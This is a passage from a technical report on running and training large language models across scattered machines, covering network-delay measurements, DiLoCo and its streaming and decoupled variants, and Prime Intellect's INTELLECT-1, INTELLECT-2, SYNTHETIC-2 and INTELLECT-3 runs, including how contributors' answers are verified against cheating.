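Compression did not help, since a 16 kB message takes less than 0.2 milliseconds to send at the speed of their Wi-Fi. Rounding the activations to 8 bits also damaged the output. When asked for the capital of France, the model listed four European capitals. Petals also uses 8 bits without noticeable loss of quality, so the simple rounding method that Berenbaum and Venkatachalam used probably caused the damage.

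They then added delay artificially to imitate a wide-area network. The last column shows the total for two users with speculative decoding.

| Added delay in each direction | One user, ordinary decoding (tokens per second) | Two users, speculative decoding (total tokens per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.5 | 41.0 |
| 10 ms | 9.9 | 37.4 |
| 50 ms | 4.7 | 18.3 |
| 100 ms | 2.8 | 11.2 |

With 100 milliseconds of added delay, ordinary decoding on a chain of only two machines ran at less than a fifth of its original speed. Each token took about 290 milliseconds longer, more than the 200 milliseconds that one round trip would add. A separate test ran the model in three parts on one laptop and simulated the network delay. At 100 milliseconds, drafting ten tokens at a time made generating a single text four times as fast. Without added delay, the best speedup was 1.44 times.

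On slower networks, the amount of data sent also limited speed. The last machine in the chain originally sent back a score for every possible next token, about 500 kB each time. With two PCs in Intel's cloud service connected through a relay, this limited the 8-billion-parameter model to a total of 2.8 tokens per second for two users. Sending only the most probable token and its probability, about 8 bytes, raised the total to 22.9. The software always picks the most probable token, so it doesn't need the other scores.

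The researchers also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, too large for any one of these PCs, on four machines in the same cloud service. It generated 1.74 tokens per second with ordinary decoding and 5.42 with speculative decoding. An earlier attempt, with the model split into seven pieces, failed when an older type of graphics processor in one PC stopped working partway through.

### Four strong machines compared with a hundred weak ones

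The speed of the Mac clusters depends on short delays and large memory, but large memory matters more. Kimi K2 Thinking takes up over 600 GB. If it filled 80% of the memory on each 8 GB graphics card, it would need at least 94 common gaming PCs. With 40 milliseconds of delay per link, network delay alone would add up to 3.8 seconds per token, while the four Macs with RDMA produce a token every 35 milliseconds. Speculative decoding at four tokens per pass would raise the gaming PCs' speed to only about one token per second, not counting computing time.

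Moving the Macs apart would do less harm in pipeline mode. Suppose four Mac Studios in four homes ran the same model this way. Two Macs with llama.cpp took 54 milliseconds per token. Four internet links would add 160 milliseconds of delay, and sending the data at 60 megabits per second would add about 8 more. The total is about 222 milliseconds per token, or between four and five tokens per second, which is several times the speed of Petals across two continents.

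A scattered pool could therefore run a very large model at a tolerable speed if it had a few machines with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory each. The cheapest Mac in Geerling's cluster cost $8,099. All four Macs together had 1.5 TB of memory, which is too little to hold Kimi K3 at 1.56 TB.

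## DiLoCo: training with rare communication

Petals, Parallax and exo run models that somebody has already trained. Training by plain data parallelism puts a far heavier load on the network. In Epoch AI's example of home computers training DeepSeek-V3, each computer has to send its gradient and receive the average at every step:

2 × 671 billion numbers × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

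Over 235,000 steps, this adds up to about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. Even with connections ten times as fast, it would take more than 500 years.

Software can change how often the nodes exchange data and how many bits they send each time. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) makes the exchanges less frequent, and its later versions also make them smaller.

### Local steps and an outer update

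Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging, a method for training a shared model on many phones without collecting the data stored on them. One round of DiLoCo goes as follows:

1. All k nodes start round t with the same shared parameters, θₜ₋₁.
2. Each node i trains alone on its own text for H steps, using AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models. It ends with its own parameters, φᵢ.
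3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones, and the nodes average these differences:

Δₜ = (1/k) · Σᵢ (θₜ₋₁ − φᵢ)

4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δₜ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters. In the usual form of Nesterov momentum, the update is

vₜ = μ · vₜ₋₁ + Δₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · (Δₜ + μ · vₜ)

Here v is a weighted sum of the differences from earlier rounds, with older rounds counting less. Douillard and colleagues set the momentum μ to 0.9 and the outer learning rate η to 0.7. The nodes communicate only in step 3, so they send data once every H training steps.

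Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average difference is 0.08. In the first round v is also 0.08, so the parameter moves by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.106, to 0.894, which is further than either node moved it. If the average difference in the next round is only 0.05, the parameter still moves by 0.112, because v still includes most of the first round's difference, which was in the same direction. With μ at 0 and η at 1, the update would average the nodes' parameters. The researchers tried outer optimizers without momentum, but these performed poorly.

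### The original experiment

In the main test, Douillard and colleagues first trained a model with 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight nodes then trained it for another 64,000 steps each, exchanging data every 500 steps, 128 times in all. The results are in perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The last column converts perplexity to loss, its natural logarithm, which most later papers report. Lower is better for both.

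| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Exchanges | Text and computation | Time | Perplexity | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One node | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 | 2.787 |
| Data parallelism, batch eight times as large | 64,000 | 8× | 1× | 15.30 | 2.728 |
| DiLoCo, eight nodes | 128 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 | 2.709 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 | 2.689 |

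DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism with one five-hundredth of the communication. The researchers tuned DiLoCo's outer optimizer but apparently did not retune ordinary training for the larger batch, so the small lead may not mean much. The last row compares DiLoCo with a stronger baseline, a single node that used the same amount of text and computation, one step after another. That node took longer but ended with a better model, so DiLoCo gets less out of each operation.

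DiLoCo worked well with irregular communication. When each node's contribution had a 50% chance of being lost, the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made it 2.9% worse. When the number of nodes grew from one to eight or shrank from eight to one during training, only the total amount of computation affected the result, which is encouraging for a pool of machines that come and go.

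Increasing the number of nodes from eight to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, although the larger group processed eight times as much text. The models were also small, with 60 to 400 million parameters. Prime Intellect later used DiLoCo over real internet links to train a model with 10 billion parameters.

### Streaming DiLoCo: smaller and smoother exchanges

The original method makes exchanges rare, but each one still involves the whole model, and the nodes stop training until the exchange is finished. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, changed this in three ways.

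They first divided the model into fragments of three layers and scheduled the fragments to be exchanged at different steps. With 100 local steps and two fragments, the nodes would exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic stays the same, but the peak falls. A 24-layer model has eight such fragments, so the nodes never send more than an eighth of the model at once.

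The second change lets the nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged update arrives one or more steps later, each node mixes it into its current parameters, which have changed slightly since the fragment was sent.

The third is to send each difference as a 4-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for the size. Each size is therefore rounded to a power of two, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The receiving nodes add the numbers at 32-bit precision so that rounding errors don't build up. This rounding did no measurable harm to the model, but sending only some of the values and setting the rest to zero made it clearly worse. Covenant-72B, a later training run, nevertheless relied on a refined form of sending only some of the values.

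The researchers compared the complete method with data parallelism on a model with 1 billion parameters, exchanging each fragment every 100 steps.

| Method | Data sent, 25 billion tokens | Loss | Data sent, 250 billion tokens | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | 441 TB | 2.67 | 4,418 TB | 2.45 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, two nodes | 1.10 TB | 2.66 | 11.05 TB | 2.45 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, four nodes | 0.55 TB | 2.73 | 5.52 TB | 2.47 |

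Two nodes matched data parallelism while sending 400 times less data. Four nodes finished about twice as fast but produced a slightly worse model, though training on more text narrowed the gap. The researchers estimate that over a 1 gigabit per second link, the shorter run would take 109 hours with data parallelism and 53 minutes with two-node streaming.

The bandwidth the nodes need fell by a factor of at least 100. In the team's simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, 1.1 gigabits per second was enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 391 for data parallelism. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the figures are about 4 gigabits and 1 terabit per second. The nodes training such a model must exchange every parameter, including the many that a given token doesn't use, so there is less computing time to overlap with each transfer.

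Four gigabits per second is still 67 times a typical household upload speed. However, that bandwidth requirement assumes nodes fast enough to finish a training step in 20 seconds. Slower nodes would need less bandwidth because they would send less data per hour.

An outside test raises a doubt about the second change. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the overlap alone, without fragments or 4-bit numbers, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps when updates arrived five steps late, and after about 500 with the settings from the streaming paper. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* concludes that exchanging the model in fragments is crucial for keeping training stable when updates arrive late. It also reports that overlap saved almost no time on the slow links it targets, because a transfer there takes far longer than five steps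 of computing.

### Does the method still work for larger models?

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight nodes. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each combination, gave every model 20 tokens of text per parameter, and had the nodes exchange data every 30 steps. They then used the resulting trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows data parallelism's loss and how far DiLoCo's was above or below it.

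| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty for using several nodes shrank as the models grew, and with two nodes it disappeared. The first DiLoCo column is for a single node, which has no other nodes to communicate with but still applies the outer update to its own progress every 30 steps. This extra momentum apparently improves training by itself.

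DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches than data parallelism. With a fixed amount of text, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so more machines can work at once and the run finishes sooner. Exchanging data between nodes less often also hurt larger models less, which matters because their exchanges take longest.

Charles and colleagues fitted curves to these results to predict the loss of larger models. The predictions for the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models were within a few per cent of the measured values. That is accurate enough for planning a run, but the methods differ by less than 1% at those sizes, so the curves can't show which would perform best at several hundred billion parameters.

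Not everyone has reproduced DiLoCo's good results. In 2025, Acker and colleagues' own version produced a worse model than data parallelism did. Google's researchers attribute the gap to DiLoCo's performance in the first stage of training, since later fine-tuning did not close it.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: training through failures

In the original and streaming versions, all nodes must reach the same step before they can average their results, so one slow or broken node holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removed this requirement. Each node, called a "learner", is a group of closely connected chips that trains a full copy of the model at its own pace.

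A central program, the synchronizer, keeps the shared parameters. It asks the learners for one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, combines the versions that arrive, applies the outer update and sends the result back. It needs an answer from only one learner to proceed, but if there is time to spare it waits briefly for more. Each learner's contribution gets the weight

w = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

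A learner that completes half as many steps as the others counts half as much. One that completes all its steps with half-sized batches counts only a quarter as much, because its results are noisier. A learner that is offline is not counted until it returns.

The short wait was important. In a test with chips of two generations, where the slowest learners were at least 18% behind, waiting for all eight learners left the chips idle 16% of the time. Proceeding as soon as one learner responded kept the chips fully busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

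To test resilience, the team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means one failure every 26 seconds. They compared their method with "elastic" data parallelism, which pauses and then continues without the broken machines. The model had 5 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens.

| Method | Time spent on useful work | Average score, text | Average score, images |
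| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic data parallelism, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic data parallelism, with failures | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners, no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners, with failures | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

About 3,300 home computers that each disconnect once a day would produce interruptions at the same rate. The result doesn't directly apply to them, because a failure in the simulation affects a small part of one learner, while a home computer that disconnects removes a whole copy of the model from training.

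In separate tests with up to 9 billion parameters and no failures, the team reports that Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism. The claim holds for text, where the 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.0, compared with 67.8 for data parallelism. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower at all three sizes tested. The team also tested compressing the exchanges. Sending 4-bit numbers raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%, so simple rounding can't go much below 4 bits without a large loss in quality.

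Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth.

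Such a network survives the loss of most of its learners, but it depends on the synchronizer. The team runs that program on stable, ordinary processors and saves copies of its state. Somebody could still stop the run by shutting down the synchronizer.

### The price of many nodes

All these experiments used few nodes. Epoch AI reads the results of Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one node to eight costs as much quality as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as one:

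1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and the same data support different ones. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula for all model sizes and numbers of nodes, in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 · M^0.0116 for N parameters and M nodes. Adding nodes raises the loss, but a larger model can make up for it. Since training text grows in step with model size, computation grows with the square of N, so the computation needed to reach the same loss grows with M to the power 2 × 0.0116 / 0.0985, or about 0.24. Compared with one node, eight nodes therefore need 1.6 times as much computation, and 10,000 nodes need almost nine times as much.

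This formula assumes that the penalty is the same for all model sizes, but the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 1.5% higher with eight nodes than with one. By the fitted curve for one node, that is equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.3 for the smallest model. Extrapolating from 1.35 at eight nodes to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of less than four.

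The multiplier could therefore be anywhere from under four to nearly nine, and even that range assumes that a trend measured up to eight nodes continues for another three orders of magnitude. There are reasons to doubt that it would. In the original experiment, the benefit of extra nodes had almost vanished by 64. Decoupled DiLoCo reports somewhat lower scores with 16 learners than with eight, but predicts that larger models and more training text will reduce the difference. With thousands of nodes, each would also get a very small share of the batch, which can make its local training unstable.

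Needing six times as much compute would be a serious but not prohibitive burden for a pool with plenty of idle machines. Training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴. At its peak, Folding@home could have supplied roughly the larger amount in 100 days.

### The 5,000-year example with DiLoCo

DiLoCo removes most of the 5,000 years. The table assumes 500 local steps between synchronizations, as in the original experiment, and 4-bit numbers sent in both directions at the same 60 megabits per second.

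| Method | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total communication time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism, 32 bits | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| 500 local steps, 32 bits | 470 | 8.3 days | 10.7 years |
| 500 local steps, 4 bits | 470 | 25 hours | 1.3 years |

Nobody has tested this combination on a model close to that size, but it suggests that training over a household connection need not be impossibly slow, especially if the nodes can keep computing during the 25-hour transfers.

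The fastest gaming cards could probably also supply the computing power if they ran day and night. Finishing in those 16 months with six times the computation would require each of 10,000 nodes to sustain about 47 trillion operations per second.

These machines have too little memory to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with DiLoCo. DiLoCo is a form of data parallelism, so every node still needs the full 10.7 TB that DeepSeek-V3 takes up in training at 16 bytes per parameter. That would fill 134 data-centre cards with 80 GB each, or about 450 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Communicating less often doesn't reduce this requirement, and neither does adding nodes, because each new node needs the same 10.7 TB.

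DiLoCo needs more memory than ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues point out in the streaming paper that each node also keeps the shared parameters from the last exchange and the outer optimizer's momentum. At 4 bytes each, these add 8 bytes per parameter, or 5.4 TB for DeepSeek-V3. Most of this can stay in slower main memory because the nodes update only one fragment at a time.

By the same rule, a home computer with an 8 GB gaming card has room to train a model of about 0.5 billion parameters with DiLoCo. A 24 GB card has room for 1.5 billion, and a Mac Studio with 512 GB for 32 billion. Moving part of the optimizer state to a PC's main memory would raise the limit somewhat but slow training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a 4-bit exchange over a household connection takes just over three minutes, so the network is no longer the obstacle. Each copy of a larger model would have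 to be split across several such machines, as Pluralis-8B was split across consumer graphics cards.

A full copy is also a problem for machines that join and leave during training. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner that joins late has to copy the parameters and two sets of optimizer averages from another learner. At 4 bytes per value, that is 8.1 TB for DeepSeek-V3, which takes seven and a half days at 100 megabits per second. A gaming PC that is online for four hours a day would need more than six weeks. The system gives a newcomer only one synchronization cycle to finish copying, so the PC could never join. In this example, a cycle lasts about a day if communication is the bottleneck.

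## Prime Intellect's runs: INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2

Google's researchers tested DiLoCo on Google's own chips and networks. Prime Intellect, a start-up that wanted to train open models by pooling other people's hardware, moved the method to rented servers and public internet connections. For *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four servers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each server had eight H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time, and the connections between the servers carried 127 to 935 megabits per second.

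Each server trained alone for 500 steps, or about 67.5 minutes, and then the servers took five minutes to average their changes, which was 6.9% of the total time. Faster servers also had to wait for slower ones, and the chips were busy 90 to 95% of the time.

Exchanging data so rarely made the model worse. In a separate comparison with four nodes, ordinary data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the nodes exchanged data every 125 steps and 11.14 at every 500 steps, the setting used across the Atlantic. Prime Intellect chose to exchange data every 100 steps for its next model.

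### INTELLECT-1: one model on three continents

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10²² FLOP. It averaged 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than a hundredth of Folding@home's peak.

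Each node was a server with eight H100s and 640 GB of graphics memory. The run began with four nodes and grew to as many as 14 at once, or 112 H100s. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia.

The eight chips in each server split one copy of the model among them and communicated over fast internal links. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy takes up 160 GB in training, which fits easily in the chips' combined memory. Only communication between servers used DiLoCo and the internet. The software kept the extra data that DiLoCo needs in the servers' main memory, so DiLoCo used no additional graphics memory.

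To send less data, the software rounded each difference to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. The levels covered six standard deviations on either side of the average, so a few extreme values could not widen the range. The receiving node converted the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them. The rounding and the 100 local steps together cut traffic to 1/400 of what data parallelism would need.

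The servers formed a ring in which each one passed partial sums to the next, so the slowest link set the pace for everyone. Connections sometimes slowed down suddenly for no apparent reason. A background program therefore kept measuring the bandwidth between servers and looked for the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible:

max over rings C of ( min over links (u, v) in C of w(u, v) )

Here w(u, v) is the bandwidth between servers u and v. By this rule, four links of 200 megabits per second are better than three of 1,000 and one of 50.

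| Location of the servers | Computing per round | Median exchange | Time spent computing | Share of the chips' theoretical speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exchange, for comparison | 38 min | none | 100% | 43% |
| United States | 38 min | 103 s | 95.7% | 41% |
| United States and Europe | 38 min | 382 s | 85.6% | 37% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 38 min | 469 s | 83.0% | 36% |

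Jaghouar and colleagues say elsewhere that communication took 2 to 10% of training time, but these measurements put it at 4 to 17%. Some exchanges across all three continents took twice as long as the median. Part of the delay came from the private network software connecting the servers, which was slower between continents than a direct connection.

### How nodes joined and failed

Each new node downloaded the current parameters and optimizer state, about 120 GB in all, from a server already in the run. This takes 32 minutes at 500 megabits per second.

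Jaghouar and colleagues first let the other nodes continue training while a new node was downloading. The new node then joined at the next exchange and was treated as having made no changes in that round. This worked, but the new node's error rose briefly in its first steps, so the team chose to pause the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes during each download instead. New nodes arrived only every few days, so the pauses took up little of the run, but this method could not work for a pool that gains a node every hour.

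Departures were much quicker to handle. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any server that had sent none for six seconds. If a server failed during an exchange, the others repeated the exchange without it. Every server held the whole model, so the run could continue with an average over, say, 11 servers instead of 12.

When four of 12 servers disappeared at once, however, the team went back to a saved copy, because losing that many together can destabilise training. The eight processes on each server also kept separate lists of the remaining participants, and differences in timing could make these lists disagree after a failure. Jaghouar and colleagues had not fully solved this.

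### How good the model was

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with models of similar size that companies had trained in single data centres. The table shows the models' scores on three of the tests, in per cent. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and guessing would score 25 per cent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

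| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 26.2 | 78.2 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 54.8 | 82.6 | 59.8 |

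INTELLECT-1 did slightly better than the smallest LLaMA on two of these tests and clearly worse on HellaSwag. It was well behind LLaMA-13B, which used only about 30% more computation. INTELLECT-1 was finished in late November 2024, but all the models it was compared with date from 2023, so it looks better than it would against newer models. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model of the same period that took a similar amount of computation but has less than a sixth of the parameters.

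It is unclear how much of the gap is due to DiLoCo, because the models were trained on different text and nobody trained an identical model in one data centre for comparison. The tests show that the method produced a working model of this size, but they can't show whether it made the model a few per cent worse.

Further training greatly improved some scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 8.1% to 38.6%, just above that of Llama 2 13B's chat version. This stage used the output of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the gain is weak evidence of how well training on scattered servers works.

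### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

With DiLoCo, every node must train a full copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Only a few machines need to do this training, while many others can generate the attempts.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this approach to improve QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already learned to reason at length. The training set had 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks, all with answers that software can check. One round went as follows:

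1. The contributors' machines downloaded recent weights and wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, 4,096 answers in all.
2. They scored the answers, running tests on any program code, and uploaded the results.
3. Validators, run by the organisers, checked that the machines had used the right model.
4. A trusted cluster trained on the approved answers in eight steps of 512 each, then sent out the new weights.

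Training compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. If four of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model can't learn from them, so the system discards the problem and the contributors generate answers to another.

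The contributors' machines worked independently of each other, like those of Folding@home's volunteers, so if one disappeared, only its unfinished answers were lost. They also needed less memory than training would. The model's weights take up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while training it takes about 512 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

But the weights change after every round, and the machines would be idle if they had to wait for each new version. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating answers with older weights. An answer from a slightly outdated model is still a real attempt with a valid score. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With weights up to four rounds old, its rewards rose just as they did in ordinary training. INTELLECT-2 normally used weights two rounds old.

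Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way was less stable than training small ones. The standard method scales each token's update by a ratio r, the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. It limits r for tokens in good answers but not for tokens in bad ones, so if the probability of a token in a bad answer has risen from 0.1% to 10%, the update becomes 100 times as large. The team capped r at 4 for tokens in bad answers, which removed the largest jumps. Other instabilities remained, and in the preliminary tests models still collapsed if training went on long enough.

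### Sending out weights and checking the answers

More than 800 nodes generated answers for INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI. *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's launch announcement for the run, lists a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards (96 GB of graphics memory in total) as enough to take part. The company planned to give weaker machines problems with shorter answers so that they would finish at about the same time as the others.

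Each new set of weights was 62 GB. The training cluster cut the file into pieces and sent them to relay servers, which passed on the first pieces while the rest were still arriving. To avoid crowding the fastest relay, each contributor's machine chose among the relays at random, with better odds for those with higher expected speeds. The broadcast took 14 minutes on average, which works out to about 590 megabits per second for each machine.

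In the main experiment, enough checked answers for the next round were ready 29 minutes after a broadcast. Training on a round took about 21 minutes, and the cluster was rarely idle because the stages overlapped.

A home connection at 100 megabits per second would need 83 minutes to download the same file. The training cluster could complete three or four rounds in that time. The relays kept only the five newest versions of the model, and the system usually rejected answers generated with outdated ones, so a machine on such a connection would have contributed little.

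Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the organisers had to expect cheating. A contributor might run a smaller or compressed model and claim credit for the full one. Petals' developers had found such fraud hard to detect because graphics cards round numbers slightly differently even when they run the correct model. Prime Intellect uses TOPLOC, a fingerprinting method that tolerates these small differences. While generating an answer, the machine records a compact fingerprint of the model's final activations every 32 tokens, which slows it by about 1%. A validator later runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This check can take as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens in one pass, as in prefill.

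Jaghouar and colleagues added checks for other tricks:

- **Stopping early to save work.** An answer had to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- **Writing with a small model and using the large one only for the fingerprint.** Such text contains unusually many tokens that the large model considers improbable.
- **Picking easy problems.** A formula based on the machine's address and the round number determined which problems it received.

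The validators checked a random selection of answers, usually within a minute. If an answer failed, the system rejected the file, penalised the contributor and removed the machine from the pool.

These rules also kept out many home computers. Contributors had to run the full 64 GB version of QwQ-32B because TOPLOC detects compressed models. At 4 bits, the model would take up only 16 GB and fit on one RTX 3090. The organisers of another run could accept compressed models, but the answers would be somewhat worse.

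Contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, or four times by another figure in the same paper, so the cluster still did around a fifth of the total. The organisers also controlled the relays, the validators and the program that assigned tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the task-assigning program and the directory of machines were potential single points of failure, and planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system. Even with that system, shutting down the training cluster would have stopped the run.

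### What INTELLECT-2 gained

The finished model was hardly better than the one it started from. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. Scores are percentages.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
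| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gain is less than one extra problem. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which the team had trained it to do. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. Rewards on the training problems did rise clearly. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the arrangement can run for two weeks on strangers' machines, but it does little to show that the arrangement can produce a better model.

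### SYNTHETIC-2: generating data with a divided model

In June 2025 Prime Intellect asked for volunteers again, this time only to generate text for a public collection of worked solutions to train other models. Many of the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is too large for most single servers.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) explains how the company used pipeline parallelism to get around this. The system grouped machines by location and task, and used micro-batches to keep them busy. When a machine failed, the system broke up its group and gave the work to others.

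The volunteers produced four million solutions in three days with 1,253 graphics processors, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). Of these, 392 were H200s and 344 were H100s, all in eight-processor servers. The remaining 41% included gaming cards such as the RTX 3090 and 4090.

Prime Intellect says the whole of DeepSeek-R1 could run on one server with eight H200s, or on two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. Neither arrangement resembles a chain of home computers, which would need at least 28 cards of 24 GB to hold the weights alone at 8 bits per parameter. Three smaller models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, also generated solutions and fit gaming cards much better. Prime Intellect does not break the output down by arrangement, so it is hard to tell how much came from divided models. It also gives no speed for generating a single text, which would have allowed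 a comparison with Petals.

The company extended TOPLOC to groups of machines. If the group's final output passes, the validators assume every machine worked honestly. If it fails, they check the machines one after another to find the first faulty one. Checking took about a twenty-fifth as much computation as generating the text again. Prime Intellect reports 37 false alarms in four million solutions. That low rate is reassuring for honest contributors but doesn't show how many dishonest results passed.

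### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

After SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect announced that its next step would be another distributed reinforcement learning run. INTELLECT-3 followed in late 2025, but according to Prime Intellect, both of its training stages ran on one cluster of 512 H200s over two months, rather than on scattered machines.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, built on GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 88.0% on the AIME 2025 math benchmark, far above INTELLECT-2's score. The two started from different models, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of training INTELLECT-3 on a central cluster.

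Prime Intellect doesn't seem to have explained the change, but the technical details suggest some reasons. The training software used Muon, an optimizer that needs complete gradient matrices. Each chip held only slices of these matrices, so the chips had to exchange slices at every training step. The team's first method for this exchange overloaded even InfiniBand, the fast network between the cluster's servers, so the engineers had to find a more efficient one.

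Generation also used the fast network. Whenever new weights were ready, the machines generating answers paused, loaded them and resumed mid-answer. The weights take up 212 GB at 16 bits, so each update would have taken 48 minutes at INTELLECT-2's broadcast speed.

Generation could still have been scattered, since each generating server worked independently of the others. Senghaas and colleagues mention that the design could extend across several clusters. INTELLECT-2 had also used a central cluster for the training itself. Convenience may have been a large part of the decision to use one cluster, because 512 identical chips in one place are easier to manage than hundreds of strangers' machines.

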